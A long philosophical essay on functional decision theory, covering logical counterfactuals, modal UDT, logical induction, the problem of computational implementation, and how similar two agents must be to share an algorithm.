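Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do doesn't help much either. If it gives an act zero probability, it can't condition on that act, because the calculation divides zero by zero. A small chance of error makes the calculation possible but may not give sensible answers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must choose between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and then she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her, and ends up $900 poorer. An evidential decision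 theorist therefore expects to lose money if she takes the $100, so she keeps taking the $1. An FDT agent ignores this correlation and takes the $100, but it relies on a graph that somebody has given it.

People have no difficulty choosing between the two bills. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, someone who knows that she will take the ten may well have a silly belief about the five, such as that she would have to be blind to take it. This belief does her no harm, because she takes the ten anyway. The formal agent, however, has an equally silly belief about the ten, which is the better option.

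### Doing whatever you prove you will not do

Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a strange but effective remedy, which Slepnev presents in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given sentence has a proof. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent won't perform some act. If so, the agent performs that act at once, a step they call "playing chicken with the universe". Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each act and chooses the act with the highest one.

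Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. His universe program runs the agent twice, once to determine what goes in box B and once to determine which boxes the agent takes.

- From the universe's code alone, the system can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000.
- Suppose it could also prove that one-boxing leads to some other amount, say $42. One-boxing can't lead to both amounts, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't take one box.
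- The agent would then take one box, by the chicken rule, and the system would have proved something false.

So if the system proves only truths, it proves only the sensible payoffs, and the agent takes one box. The agent derives the connection between its function and the prediction from the code, in which the same program appears twice. It doesn't have to imagine a world where its function has another output, and nobody has to give it an arrow from the function to the prediction. For a functional decision theorist, this is probably the most encouraging result in the area.

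Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the simple agents he studies, this kind of strategy is the only one that guarantees the best outcome. He is dissatisfied with the strategy because the agent protects itself by making sure that it can't foresee its own choice, and it might delete the rule if it could. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

A later design, modal UDT, gets much the same effect without a separate rule. *From halting oracles to modal logic* derives it from Slepnev's agent using provability logic, a branch of modal logic in which the box above obeys Löb's theorem. The agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I do this, that will happen" and performs the act paired with the best outcome. Suppose it could prove that it won't take the five. Then "if I take the five, I get 10" would also be provable, because its "if" part would be provably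 false, and so the agent might take the five after all. A vacuous proof now counts in favor of an act, where before it counted against one. If the agent took the five for that reason, it would falsify what the system had proved, so a system that proves only truths contains no proof that the agent won't take the five.

Modal UDT still chooses badly in some cases. Suppose there are two bills, and the right-hand one is worth $5. The left-hand one is worth $10, unless the system can prove that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth nothing. The system proves only truths, so if the agent took the left-hand bill, it would get $10. But to choose that bill, the agent needs a proof that taking it leads to $10. Such a proof would also show that if the agent provably doesn't take the left-hand bill, then it doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove that the agent doesn't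 take it. But the agent would take it, having found a proof that doing so leads to $10, so the system would have proved something false. Therefore no such proof exists, and the agent takes the $5 bill.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, one can prove that they cooperate if their cooperation is provable. By Löb's theorem, their cooperation is therefore provable, so they cooperate. The same circular reasoning cost the other agent five dollars. Proof search can show which outputs go together, but whether the agent benefits depends on how it uses what it has proved.

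### What logical induction supplies

These agents either prove a statement or learn nothing about it, and they often have an oracle that nobody could build. It would be better to have an agent that could assign a sensible probability to a mathematical statement before anyone has proved or refuted it. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows how to construct one. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where efficient programs trade in mathematical statements. The prices must prevent any of these programs from exploiting the market, which roughly means that none can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

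A reasoner of this kind, called a logical inductor, learns to predict the results of long computations and to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. It can even handle a sentence such as "on day n, you will give this sentence a probability below 80%", which would be false if the reasoner were confident that it was true. Over a sequence of such sentences, its probabilities converge on 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether a given probability will be above or below 80%.

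So logical induction gives a good account of the mathematician before she reads the proof, but a much weaker one afterwards. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists it as unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about counterpossibilities.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant explains part of the difficulty. Suppose an agent chooses between the two bills by consulting a logical inductor, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader bets all of it that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten, and the bet is cancelled if the agent takes the five. Because of the bet, the agent expects nothing from the ten and takes the five, so the trader gets its money back and can make the same bet the next day. Traders lose money on false predictions, but the market never tests a prediction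 about an act that the agent doesn't perform. In a case this simple, the inductor could avoid the problem by using what it can prove about the payoffs. Garrabrant is more concerned with cases where it can't prove what the payoffs are in time.

The obvious remedy, making the agent occasionally try each act at random, does teach it to take the ten, but it can fail when rewards depend on a prediction, because a random act is not a typical one. Garrabrant considers an agent that gets a small reward for taking the ten and a large one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it can't foresee the random trials. In those trials the agent always does better with the ten, because the prediction is the same whichever it takes. The agent learns to take the ten nearly every time, and the predictor learns to expect this, so the agent misses the large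 reward.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example, in which a job applicant wants to be a security guard and her interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go undetected and do her no harm, but she would lose the job if she were the kind of person who steals. She needs to know what happens if she steals as a matter of course, and experimenting on herself would only show her what happens when she steals unpredictably.

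### Supposing something that could have been true

Schwarz doesn't see why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggests she could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". There are possible agents who choose A, so this is an ordinary contingent claim.

Supposing that the agent had been a different kind of chooser seems to work in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who examined her yesterday would have left box B empty if she had been the kind who takes both boxes, and filled it if she had been the kind who takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, being a different kind of chooser wouldn't have given her the lesion or removed it. She can therefore take one box in the first problem and smoke in the second, as FDT recommends, without imagining anything impossible.

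She has to imagine that she was already that kind of agent when the predictor examined her. If she imagines becoming one only as she decides, the prediction doesn't change and she is reasoning as causal decision theory recommends. Causal decision theorists will ask why she should imagine a different past. Schwarz, who takes both boxes, offers the proposal as a clearer way to state the theory, not as advice to reason this way.

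The proposal also covers fewer cases than FDT. Suppose the agent's twin lives on the far side of the universe and came to reason as she does independently. If the agent had been a different kind of chooser, her twin would still have been the same, so supposing this gives her no reason to cooperate. It does give her a reason if her twin is a copy made from her. An FDT agent cooperates in both cases, because the impossible supposition connects even systems that have no common cause.

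Some critics of FDT think it gets the order of explanation wrong. On their view, a function describes how a physical system responds to its inputs, so the system's responses determine which function it computes. If the agent had taken both boxes, a different function would have described her, but no function would have had a different output. Likewise, her twin's responses determine which function describes the twin.

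Defenders reply that a person's brain carries out a decision procedure that determines what her hand does. This is most convincing for a machine that someone designed to compute a particular function. A programmer who wants a squaring program writes code to match that function, so it makes some sense to say that the program returns 49 because seven squared is 49. But nobody built a human being to match a decision function. Critics can agree that the workings of her brain move her hand and still regard the function as a summary of those workings.

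Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of their theory, FDT′, that avoids impossible outputs. An FDT′ agent goes through a list of *other* decision functions, works out how well she would do with each in place of her own, and imitates the best. They reject FDT′ because the predictor predicts the agent's actual function. To keep the prediction in line with her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the substitute, which again supposes an impossible output.

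They seem to dismiss FDT′ too quickly. If the agent had had another function all along, a predictor who studied her would have studied an agent with that function and predicted accordingly. This is possible. The agent can also choose a substitute that matches her own function in every other decision problem, which answers Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed. Their objection is sound when the other party didn't get its model from her. The distant twin would still compute the original function, so FDT′ would have to change the twin's function as well.

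One could do that directly by putting the substitute function in both places. Benson-Tilsen remarks that an agent in his simple universes could evaluate its options this way, by asking what the universe would return with a different policy in the agent's position. It would get the right values and avoid spurious proofs. He sets the method aside because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise other copies of themselves. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that anyone who describes a decision problem as a world with a gap, where we can put different agents, has already done most of the work needed to solve it. If we knew where all the gaps were, we could fill them with possible functions and would not have to consider impossible outputs. But to find the gaps, we have to decide which physical systems are computing the agent's function.

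## Two calculators and the question of what a machine computes

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no fact settles which systems those are. He imagines two calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign land. The foreign one is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we would expect none and leaves it out where we would expect one. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary one shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

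If "−" means in that country what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If "−" marks a positive number there, and its absence a negative one, both machines are adding and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is nothing to discover beyond the two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody reads the display.

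He concludes that FDT's advice is indeterminate even when the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a full simulation of the agent, because whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how its symbols are read. FDT tells her to take one box if it does and both if it doesn't. He expects the same problem for any account of when two algorithms are similar or when one's output depends on another's.

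### A rock that runs a program

Philosophers of computation have worried about this since the 1970s, when Ian Hinckfuss reportedly pointed out that a bucket of water in the sun could count as implementing a person's mental organisation. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, sets out the best-known version, which Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Take an abstract machine with two states, A and B, that runs through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:06, changing once a minute. A rock's complete physical state also changes slightly from minute to minute and never repeats. Call its states at those seven times S0 to S6. Now define two broader states:

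- a: the rock is in S0, S2, S4 or S6;
- b: the rock is in S1, S3 or S5.

The rock passes from a to b and back exactly when the machine passes from A to B and back. The same method works for any machine of this kind without inputs or outputs, so Putnam concluded that ordinary physical objects implement all of them. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

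If an object could implement a program just by matching a single run of it, as Putnam's rock does, FDT would be hopeless, because every rock would be running every agent's decision procedure. David Chalmers replied that implementation requires much more. The object's transitions must be reliable, and they must also mirror the transitions that the machine would have made from other states, including those it never entered. Chalmers also pointed out that the states of a complicated program are combinations of many parts that depend on one another in particular ways, and very few objects have parts with the same dependencies. A rock implements only trivial machines, such as one with a single state.

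*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes much the same distinction between interpreting a system and saying what it implements. We can map almost any sequence of events onto a computation afterwards, but a system implements the computation only if interfering with its parts would systematically change what it does later. This fits FDT, because a function assigns an output to every input. A system that matches the agent's output once doesn't necessarily compute the same function, just as two calculators don't compute the same function merely because both are pink.

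Mechanistic accounts, associated especially with Gualtiero Piccinini, also require that a computer be a mechanism whose function is to process variables that any suitable medium could carry. *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism* gives digestion as an example of what this excludes. The digestive system is a mechanism with a function, but it doesn't compute because its function isn't to process such variables.

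### One device, two logic gates

Shagrir accepts that Chalmers has dealt with the rock, but he describes a simple device that meets all of Chalmers's conditions and still computes two different functions. It has two input wires and one output wire. Call a voltage low if it is under 2.5 volts, middle if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is between 5 and 10. The device's output is as follows:

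| | Input 2 low | Input 2 middle | Input 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 low | low | middle | middle |
| Input 1 middle | middle | middle | middle |
| Input 1 high | middle | middle | high |

If "1" stands for a high voltage and "0" for anything less, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If "1" instead stands for a middle or high voltage and "0" for a low one, the output is 0 only if both inputs are 0, so the device computes OR. Each reading is correct for every input, and the wiring is the same for both. Shagrir says one could combine such devices into a machine that carries out two large computations at once, with the same number of gates in each.

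A defender of FDT might answer that AND and OR are the same function in different notation, since swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other. But some ambiguities are more than notational. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish how we interpret a system's states from how we group its physical conditions into states. A slide rule illustrates the first. It physically adds two lengths, but its scale is logarithmic, so the user reads off a product. If we relabel each number x as 2 to the power x, then 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32.

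For the second, they describe another device with three voltage levels. It gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise. If only high counts as 1, it computes "exactly one of these". If middle counts as 1 too, it computes "at least one of these". No relabelling can turn one of these functions into the other, because the first returns 1 for two of the four possible pairs of inputs and the second returns 1 for three. (Shagrir's earlier paper has a device that is meant to do the same for "exactly one" and "not both", but it doesn't work as described. Two middle voltages would count as 1 and 1 under the second grouping, and the output would be 1 where "not both" requires 0.)

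Philosophers who want each system to have a single computational identity disagree about which grouping determines it. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst choose the finest one, with three levels, while Piccinini thinks the right grouping depends on how the device interacts with its surroundings. Others appeal to what the states represent or to what scientists are trying to explain. So there is no agreed account for FDT to adopt.

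### How much of this changes the advice

The foreign calculator is a weaker objection to FDT than MacAskill supposes. The predictor's simulation of the agent could work the same way, printing "both boxes" whenever her function returns "one box", and the reverse. The predictor knows this and fills box B when the simulation prints "both boxes". Whether the simulation is running her algorithm in an odd notation or a different algorithm that works out her answer and then reverses it, box B is full if her function returns "one box" and empty if it returns "both boxes". An agent following FDT considers what depends on her function's output, and something can depend on that output without being identical to it. One commenter on MacAskill's essay makes a similar point with a simulation that answers in French.

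MacAskill could reply that this assumes the simulation depends on her function at all. It does assume this, and a critic who already rejected that dependence will still reject it. But the calculator example was meant to raise a new difficulty, and the dependence is equally plausible on both readings of the minus sign.

Ambiguous groupings are more troublesome, but the rest of the problem often settles which grouping matters. Suppose an agent takes one box if and only if two considerations both favour it, so her function is AND. Somebody feeds the same two considerations into Shagrir's device as high or low voltages, and a mechanism fills box B if the output is above 5 volts. The money then depends on whether the output is high, so here the device is an AND gate. If the mechanism responded to anything above 2.5 volts, the device would act as an OR gate, and the mechanism would fill the box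 for some agents who are going to take both boxes. We can therefore tell which differences in voltage matter to the agent without deciding what the device really computes.

That doesn't tell her whether her function is responsible for those differences. If the device computes AND, then according to FDT its output would have been different if AND had returned something else. But if Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst are right, the device computes a three-valued function, which isn't hers. She then needs a further reason to think the three-valued function would have been different too, and the mechanism attached to the box can't give her one.

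### Could an agent control part of the economy?

MacAskill's other example concerns which processes count as running an agent's algorithm. Most accounts of computation allow a process to run many algorithms at once. Suppose the process underlying some aspect of the US economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's algorithm. To imagine her function returning something else, she would have to imagine the economy changing too. The change in the economy could easily matter more than the million dollars in box B, but MacAskill thinks it is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

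Chalmers's conditions make such a match extremely unlikely for an agent as complicated as a human being, because part of the economy would have to respond as she would to every situation she could face. If part of it did, perhaps because a bank set its interest rates by running a copy of her, a functional decision theorist would want her to take the bank into account, since the copy would be her twin. MacAskill's example sounds absurd partly because we picture a loose resemblance between a person and a market, which would not meet Chalmers's conditions.

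However, Chalmers's conditions exclude so much only because the program is complex. He accepts that a system that implements a complicated machine typically implements simpler ones as well. If we describe the agent's function merely as "return yes if both conditions hold", every safe that needs two keys computes it. A defender of FDT can't simply insist on the most detailed description, because a predictor with only a rough model of the agent doesn't share all her details. A more detailed description excludes more of the economy, but also more of the predictors that FDT was meant to handle.

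A functional decision theorist could use the mechanistic accounts to reply that nothing gave the economy the function of computing this woman's choices. This would exclude the economy, but for a reason that seems foreign to FDT. Suppose lightning struck a heap of scrap and fused it into a working calculator. Nobody designed it, so it computes nothing on an account that ties function to design or selection. Yet it would show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 as reliably as any other calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares could hardly deny that its display depends on the sum, since they extend subjunctive dependence to a calculator built by aliens. A device's purpose may explain why scientists call it a computer, but it is hard to see why that purpose should affect what an agent controls.

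Demski, a careful defender of FDT, accepts that the economy poses a problem. Commenting on MacAskill's essay, he agrees that a successful account of implementation shouldn't have this consequence, and he calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

### The same facts in the philosophy of mind

Demski's reply to the claim that there are no facts about which algorithm a process runs is that we need such facts anyway. Many people believe that whether a creature is suffering depends on which computations it runs, whatever it is made of. They would have to give up that belief if there were no fact about which computations it runs. Demski also says he needs these facts to reason about which of several identical observers he might be.

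This shows that MacAskill's argument has an unwelcome implication, but some philosophers gladly accept it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) starts from a gate that computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and a different function if it means "false". It infers that computation exists only relative to an observer and therefore can't be what makes anything conscious. Demski reasons in the opposite direction, from the premise that suffering is computational to the conclusion that there are facts about what a system computes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* supports him by locating those facts in the system's causal organisation, although it leaves open whether the system's surroundings also help determine them.

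Shagrir's devices pose a difficulty for Demski even if such facts exist. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), Shagrir argues that on Chalmers's theory one physical system could have two entire minds, and counts this against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers doesn't see this as a problem, since a powerful computer running two AI programs might also have two minds. Perhaps a device that computes two functions is not a problem for FDT either, provided that the agent knows which function affects her payoff.

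A more serious problem for Demski's reply is that the two theories need different facts. A computational theory of mind is about how a system gets from input to output. Its supporters usually reject behaviourism because they think two creatures could behave alike in every situation and still differ mentally. FDT, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, is about the function, which two different internal processes may share. So we might learn from a theory of consciousness exactly which internal processes are going on in the agent and the predictor without learning whether the predictor's output depends on the agent's. Knowing the processes would settle that question only if the two were running the same one, because they would then also compute the same function.

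Demski also suggests a more modest position. Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective, and the agent's view of what depends on her function could be subjective in the same way. He admits that adding more indeterminacy is still a drawback. This position would also weaken the claim of control, because two agents in the same situation could control different things merely by modelling it differently.

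### Matches an agent can check

In July 2026, a defender of FDT proposed to do without a general account of when two algorithms are the same. The proposal, called pragmatic FDT, tells an agent to look for matches between her own decision process and other parts of the world, and to use only those she has good reason to believe in. It has four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and how much it is worth. This is the default.
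2. Search for processes elsewhere that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process.
3. For each of them, find the best way for her to respond to her inputs, on the assumption that in choosing it she also sets the corresponding responses of the other process. Weight the result by the probability p that the match is real. With probability 1 − p, the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. If the best result beats the default, act on it. Otherwise, do what CDT says.

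Two functions f and g count as isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling φ of their inputs and outputs such that

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that matters. With the two calculators, φ leaves the sum that the user types in alone and reverses the sign of the result, so the calculators match and nobody has to ask what "−" means in the foreign land.

By itself, this definition is far too broad. An agent who would take one box in 50 of 100 possible problems and both boxes in the other 50 matches, under some relabelling, a machine that sorts the numbers from 1 to 100 into odd and even. We can pair each problem where she takes one box with an odd number, and each of the others with an even number. In general, two functions with finitely many inputs match under some relabelling whenever their outputs can be paired so that both outputs in each pair come from the same number of inputs.

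The proposal relies on its other conditions to exclude such cases. The agent must have evidence for the match, such as knowing that the other machine runs her code, or having tried hard to find an input on which the two differ. She must also be able to gain by acting on it. Nobody has found a match of this kind between a human brain and the US economy, so she can ignore the economy. The machine that sorts numbers is excluded because she would already have to know what she is going to choose in order to pair today's problem with the right number. With an exact copy, she can be confident of the match before she decides. Requiring this advance confidence seems a sensible test, and it also excludes Putnam's rock. But it can't be enough on its own, because she could be equally confident in advance that her choice will match a gene.

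The fourth step needs a small repair. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist who expects both twins to defect values defecting at $1,000. Cooperating on the basis of a match is worth p × $1,000,000, so it beats defecting if p is more than 0.001. But if she starts out expecting her twin to cooperate, she values defecting at $1,001,000. Cooperating on the basis of a match can't be worth that much, so she defects against her exact copy. Once she expects to defect, she should expect the copy to defect too, and cooperating looks better again. She is in much the same position as the traveller in Death in Damascus.

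The remedy is to apply the same weights to the default act. Let c be the probability that the twin cooperates if the match is not real.

- Cooperate: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × c × 1,000,000
- Defect: 1,000 + (1 − p) × c × 1,000,000

She should now cooperate whenever p is above 0.001, whatever c is. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 0.5005 if an unmatched twin makes the same choice half the time by chance.

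With that repair, pragmatic FDT gives definite advice in many cases where critics say that FDT gives none. On this proposal, two agents may rightly act differently because one is better at finding matches. It is less clear that either of them controls anything. An agent can vary the inputs to her own process and another, and find that their outputs match, suitably relabelled, over a wide range of inputs. But to apply FDT, she needs to know how the other process would have responded to the *same* input if her own response had been different. No test of this kind can show that, because neither process ever gives a different response to the same input. A causal decision theorist can accept every test result and still hold the twin's choice fixed.

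The third step fills this gap with an assumption, and the proposal deliberately omits any theory of impossible worlds that could justify it. The proposal is therefore a rule of thumb, closer to Yudkowsky's 2009 "as though" than to a claim that the agent controls its algorithm's output.

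## How similar must another agent be to run the same algorithm?

Even if an agent had a perfect account of implementation and could list every function her brain computes, she would still have to decide which one to call hers. One function maps everything she could ever perceive, remember and want to an act. Another maps prisoner's dilemmas to acts, and another maps decisions about money to acts. Her choice of function determines who else is computing it, and so whose behaviour she controls.

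### Three candidates

The most detailed candidate for her algorithm is the whole mapping that her brain carries out. A less detailed one is her way of handling problems like this one, which leaves out how she would decide where to go on holiday or whom to marry. The most general is FDT itself, a procedure that anyone could follow.

Suppose an agent who follows FDT is in a prisoner's dilemma. Her partner might be an exact duplicate of her. It might be her sister, who has never heard of FDT and is unlike her in most ways, but who always makes the same choice as her in such dilemmas. Or it might be a stranger who follows FDT.

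| What she calls her algorithm | Duplicate | Sister | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| her whole mapping | runs it | does not | does not |
| her way of handling prisoner's dilemmas | runs it | runs it | may run it |
| FDT itself | runs it | does not | runs it |

A more general description of her algorithm can exclude some people as well as include new ones. If she describes it as FDT rather than as a way of handling prisoner's dilemmas, the stranger now counts as running the same algorithm, but her sister no longer does.

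The variable in the equation for FDT stands for the output of her procedure on her own probabilities, graph and observations. The stranger has different probabilities, so his output is a separate variable, just as 6288 + 1049 is a separate sum from 6288 + 1048. Unless somebody adds further arrows to the graph, she controls only the outputs of people who share both her procedure and her inputs. Even a duplicate in a room of a different colour has a slightly different input. To include him, she must leave the colour of the walls out of her description of the input, and the equation doesn't specify what else she may leave out.

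Realistic cases tend to call for the intermediate description. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adapts a reader's autopilot example to three human pilots who control a plane by majority vote. They aren't clones, but they work from the same data and know this about one another. Each votes either to fly on or to divert to the nearest airport. Diverting is best if cosmic rays have damaged one of the pilots, but the chance of that is tiny.

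Three pilots vote on whether to fly on or divert, and each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. Healthy pilots agree, so a disagreement means that one of the others is damaged. A causal decision theorist therefore votes to divert, which makes no difference if the others agree and is right if they disagree. If all three reason like this, they divert on every flight. Schwarz finds this perplexing at first glance, because it seems obvious that they should fly on. An FDT pilot votes to fly on if the other two are running her algorithm. They are if her algorithm is a trained pilot's way of reading the instruments, but not if it is her whole mapping from inputs to outputs.

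An agent who takes FDT itself to be her algorithm can lose money. A commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* imagines a very intelligent human in a prisoner's dilemma with a machine that has cooperated with several FDT agents. The human correctly works out that an FDT agent would cooperate, so she cooperates. The machine defects because it has worked out that she would cooperate whatever it did. With the payoffs from the twins' dilemma, the machine gets $1,001,000 and she gets nothing. She reached the same conclusion as an FDT agent, but the machine's cooperation never depended on hers.

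### Procreation

Schwarz thinks that FDT agents are committed to the most general description, since they ask what would happen if FDT recommended a different act. His case Procreation is meant to show the consequences of this commitment. An agent is deciding whether to have children. She is certain that they would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

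Schwarz gives no figures, so let existing be worth 1,000 to her, let having children cost her 100, and let there be a 0.3 chance that her father ran the function she is running now. If that function returns "no children", there is a 0.3 chance that he had none. An FDT agent therefore calculates:

- Children: 1,000 − 100 = 900
- No children: 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 700

She has children and is miserable. A causal decision theorist can't affect what her father did, so she compares 900 with 1,000, stays childless and is happy. An FDT agent with these values will have children whenever the chance of a match is above 0.1.

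The chance that her father ran the same algorithm depends on how she describes it. If it is her whole mapping, he almost certainly didn't run it, and she chooses not to have children. If it is her way of deciding about children, the chance depends on how far such things run in families. If it is FDT, the chance is roughly the probability that her father followed FDT when he made the same choice. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that she is a different kind of chooser. This supposition doesn't change her father, so she again chooses not to have children.

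Several readers of Schwarz's post replied that the case is impossible. One asked in 2019 why the father had children. Presumably he also wanted to exist and thought that his own father had reasoned as he did, and so on back through the generations. But the first ancestor in the line had no such father, and so no reason to accept the misery. He would have stayed childless, and the agent would never have been born. Schwarz answered that he hadn't meant the match to be certain. If the father only probably followed FDT, he may have had children for some other reason, and the case is possible.

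The objection isn't decisive even if it's certain that every ancestor ran the same function. Each ancestor has children because he *believes* that his father reasoned as he does. A first ancestor who held that belief falsely would have had children too.

A reader in 2022 made a better version of the point. The daughter has a special reason to have children, but it doesn't follow that her father had it too. If he didn't, he faced a different choice, and the two choices aren't linked. Schwarz replied that she needs only some reason to believe that the choices were the same. The reader's point helps FDT because it makes a match less likely, since the father must have shared her beliefs about fathers as well as her theory. But it doesn't guarantee that the probability of a match is below 0.1. And a defender who requires such a close match here can hardly require less of the three pilots, who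 also differ in what they believe.

Another reader called the comparison unfair because refusing gives the causal agent a good life and the FDT agent no life at all. This reader assumes what Schwarz disputes, that the FDT agent wouldn't exist if she refused. Both women already exist, and neither would vanish by refusing. It would be fairer to compare whole families. If daughters always shared their fathers' theory, causal families would die out, while FDT families would continue at 900 each. This makes FDT a good theory for one's father to have followed, but it doesn't mean that a daughter who has already been born should follow it.

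### Measuring similarity

An FDT agent might not need to choose one description if she can measure how similar her father's reasoning was to hers. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, from June 2026, that there is no suitable measure. He asks whether a change in his own algorithm would also change his brother's, or that of an almost exact copy. The answer can't depend on irrelevant similarities, such as whether they make similar jokes. It also can't depend only on how strongly their choices are correlated, because an FDT agent who relied on correlation would give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

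One could try to save the correlational measure by applying it only to other algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog replies by imagining a lesion that is harmless in itself. An algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her smoking is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so on the amended theory she should not smoke, although smoking still does her no harm. He concludes that there is no privileged way, apart from correlation, to say how similar two algorithms are.

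No single score seems able to measure how similar two algorithms are. A score based on outputs would treat bubble sort and quicksort as alike because they always return the same sorted list, even though they go through quite different steps. A score based on steps would treat two programs as alike if they shared every line but the last, where one of them reverses its answer. An overall rate of agreement also falls short, because a near-copy that agrees with the agent on about 99 problems in 100 may still disagree on the one the agent now faces.

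But FDT only requires that both agents' outputs depend on the same calculation, and the agents need not be similar otherwise. The program that reverses its answer never agrees with its partner, yet its output depends on the same calculation. Similarly, a calculator that rounds to the nearest ten shows 7340 for 6288 + 1048. It computes a different function from an ordinary calculator, but it works out the sum along the way, and if the sum had been 3159, it would presumably have shown 3160. Two sisters may likewise go through the same reasoning and then use the result differently. The step they share is more than a correlation.

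This reply works best for programs, because an engineer can point to the line that does the adding, but nobody can point to the corresponding part of a sister's thinking. The commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto about a predictor who wants to simulate an agent for whom some digit of pi is even when it is really odd. Soto sees no principled way to single out the part of the agent's computation that works out whether the digit is even. The post's author answered that some part of it obviously does. Both could be right, because a part can exist without a sharp boundary. But where we draw the boundary affects how many other people contain the same part.

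*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the July 2026 proposal for pragmatic FDT, requires only that two agents respond alike to the inputs that matter to the decision. Two negotiators from the same culture may react alike to an insulting offer and differ in everything else. The sisters match by this standard, and so do the pilots. Two thermostats with no shared circuitry also match, since both switch the heating on when a room gets too cold. But neither thermostat depends on the other. If one had left the heating off, the other would presumably still have switched it on.

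### The duplicate who chooses differently

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox in which an agent should have done the opposite of whatever she does. She is in a prisoner's dilemma with someone who has been psychologically identical to her until now, and who defects. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she doesn't control his choice and should have defected. If she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so she does control his choice and should have cooperated.

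He grants that if she based her decision on the duplicate's, they couldn't be running exactly the same algorithm. He therefore supposes that she doesn't, and asks what she has most *objective* reason to do, meaning what would be best given all the facts, including those she doesn't know.

Suppose that an agent and her duplicate are both deterministic and have the same inputs. If the duplicate defects, she does too, so she never cooperates with a defector, and FDT doesn't require her to imagine doing so. She considers what would happen if the function they share returned "cooperate". Both would then cooperate, so she ought to cooperate, and if both in fact defect, both make a mistake. This advice is stable. To restart the paradox, a critic has to hold the duplicate's defection fixed while changing hers, on the ground that the duplicate's defection is a fact. But causal and functional decision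 theorists already disagree about whether to hold it fixed, and the paradox gives neither side a new argument. In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog exempts perfectly correlated algorithms from his claim that FDT gives no results.

Chance doesn't revive the paradox either. Suppose that each duplicate's choice is partly random, and that what they share is a probability r of cooperating. One may then cooperate while the other defects, though they run the same algorithm. If their random processes are independent, each can expect

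r² × 1,000,000 + r(1 − r) × 0 + (1 − r)r × 1,001,000 + (1 − r)² × 1,000 = 1,000 + 999,000 × r.

An FDT agent wants r to be as close to 1 as possible. If her duplicate defects anyway, she was unlucky and needn't conclude that his algorithm was different from hers.

The paradox is a bigger problem for the idea that a decision function is a mapping. Two mappings are the same only if they agree on every input, including today's. Suppose the duplicate's brain differs from the agent's in a tiny physical way that has never affected his thinking but might affect this choice. Then whether they have the same function depends on what the agent does now, as the paradox requires.

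A defender can avoid the objection by identifying an algorithm by its steps instead of its outputs. Whether two machines run the same program then doesn't depend on what the program returns. Many defenders probably think of algorithms this way already. But on this view bubble sort and quicksort are different algorithms, and a predictor who reaches the agent's answer by a shortcut isn't running the agent's algorithm. This conflicts with FDT, which is supposed to cover agents who compute the same function by different steps.

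### Degrees, models and exact copies

Demski suggests in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that dependence can be partial. In his example, a tenth of Scots read a particular fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why the agent, who is also Scottish, takes both boxes. He thinks that if she had taken one box, those readers would quite possibly have done so too.

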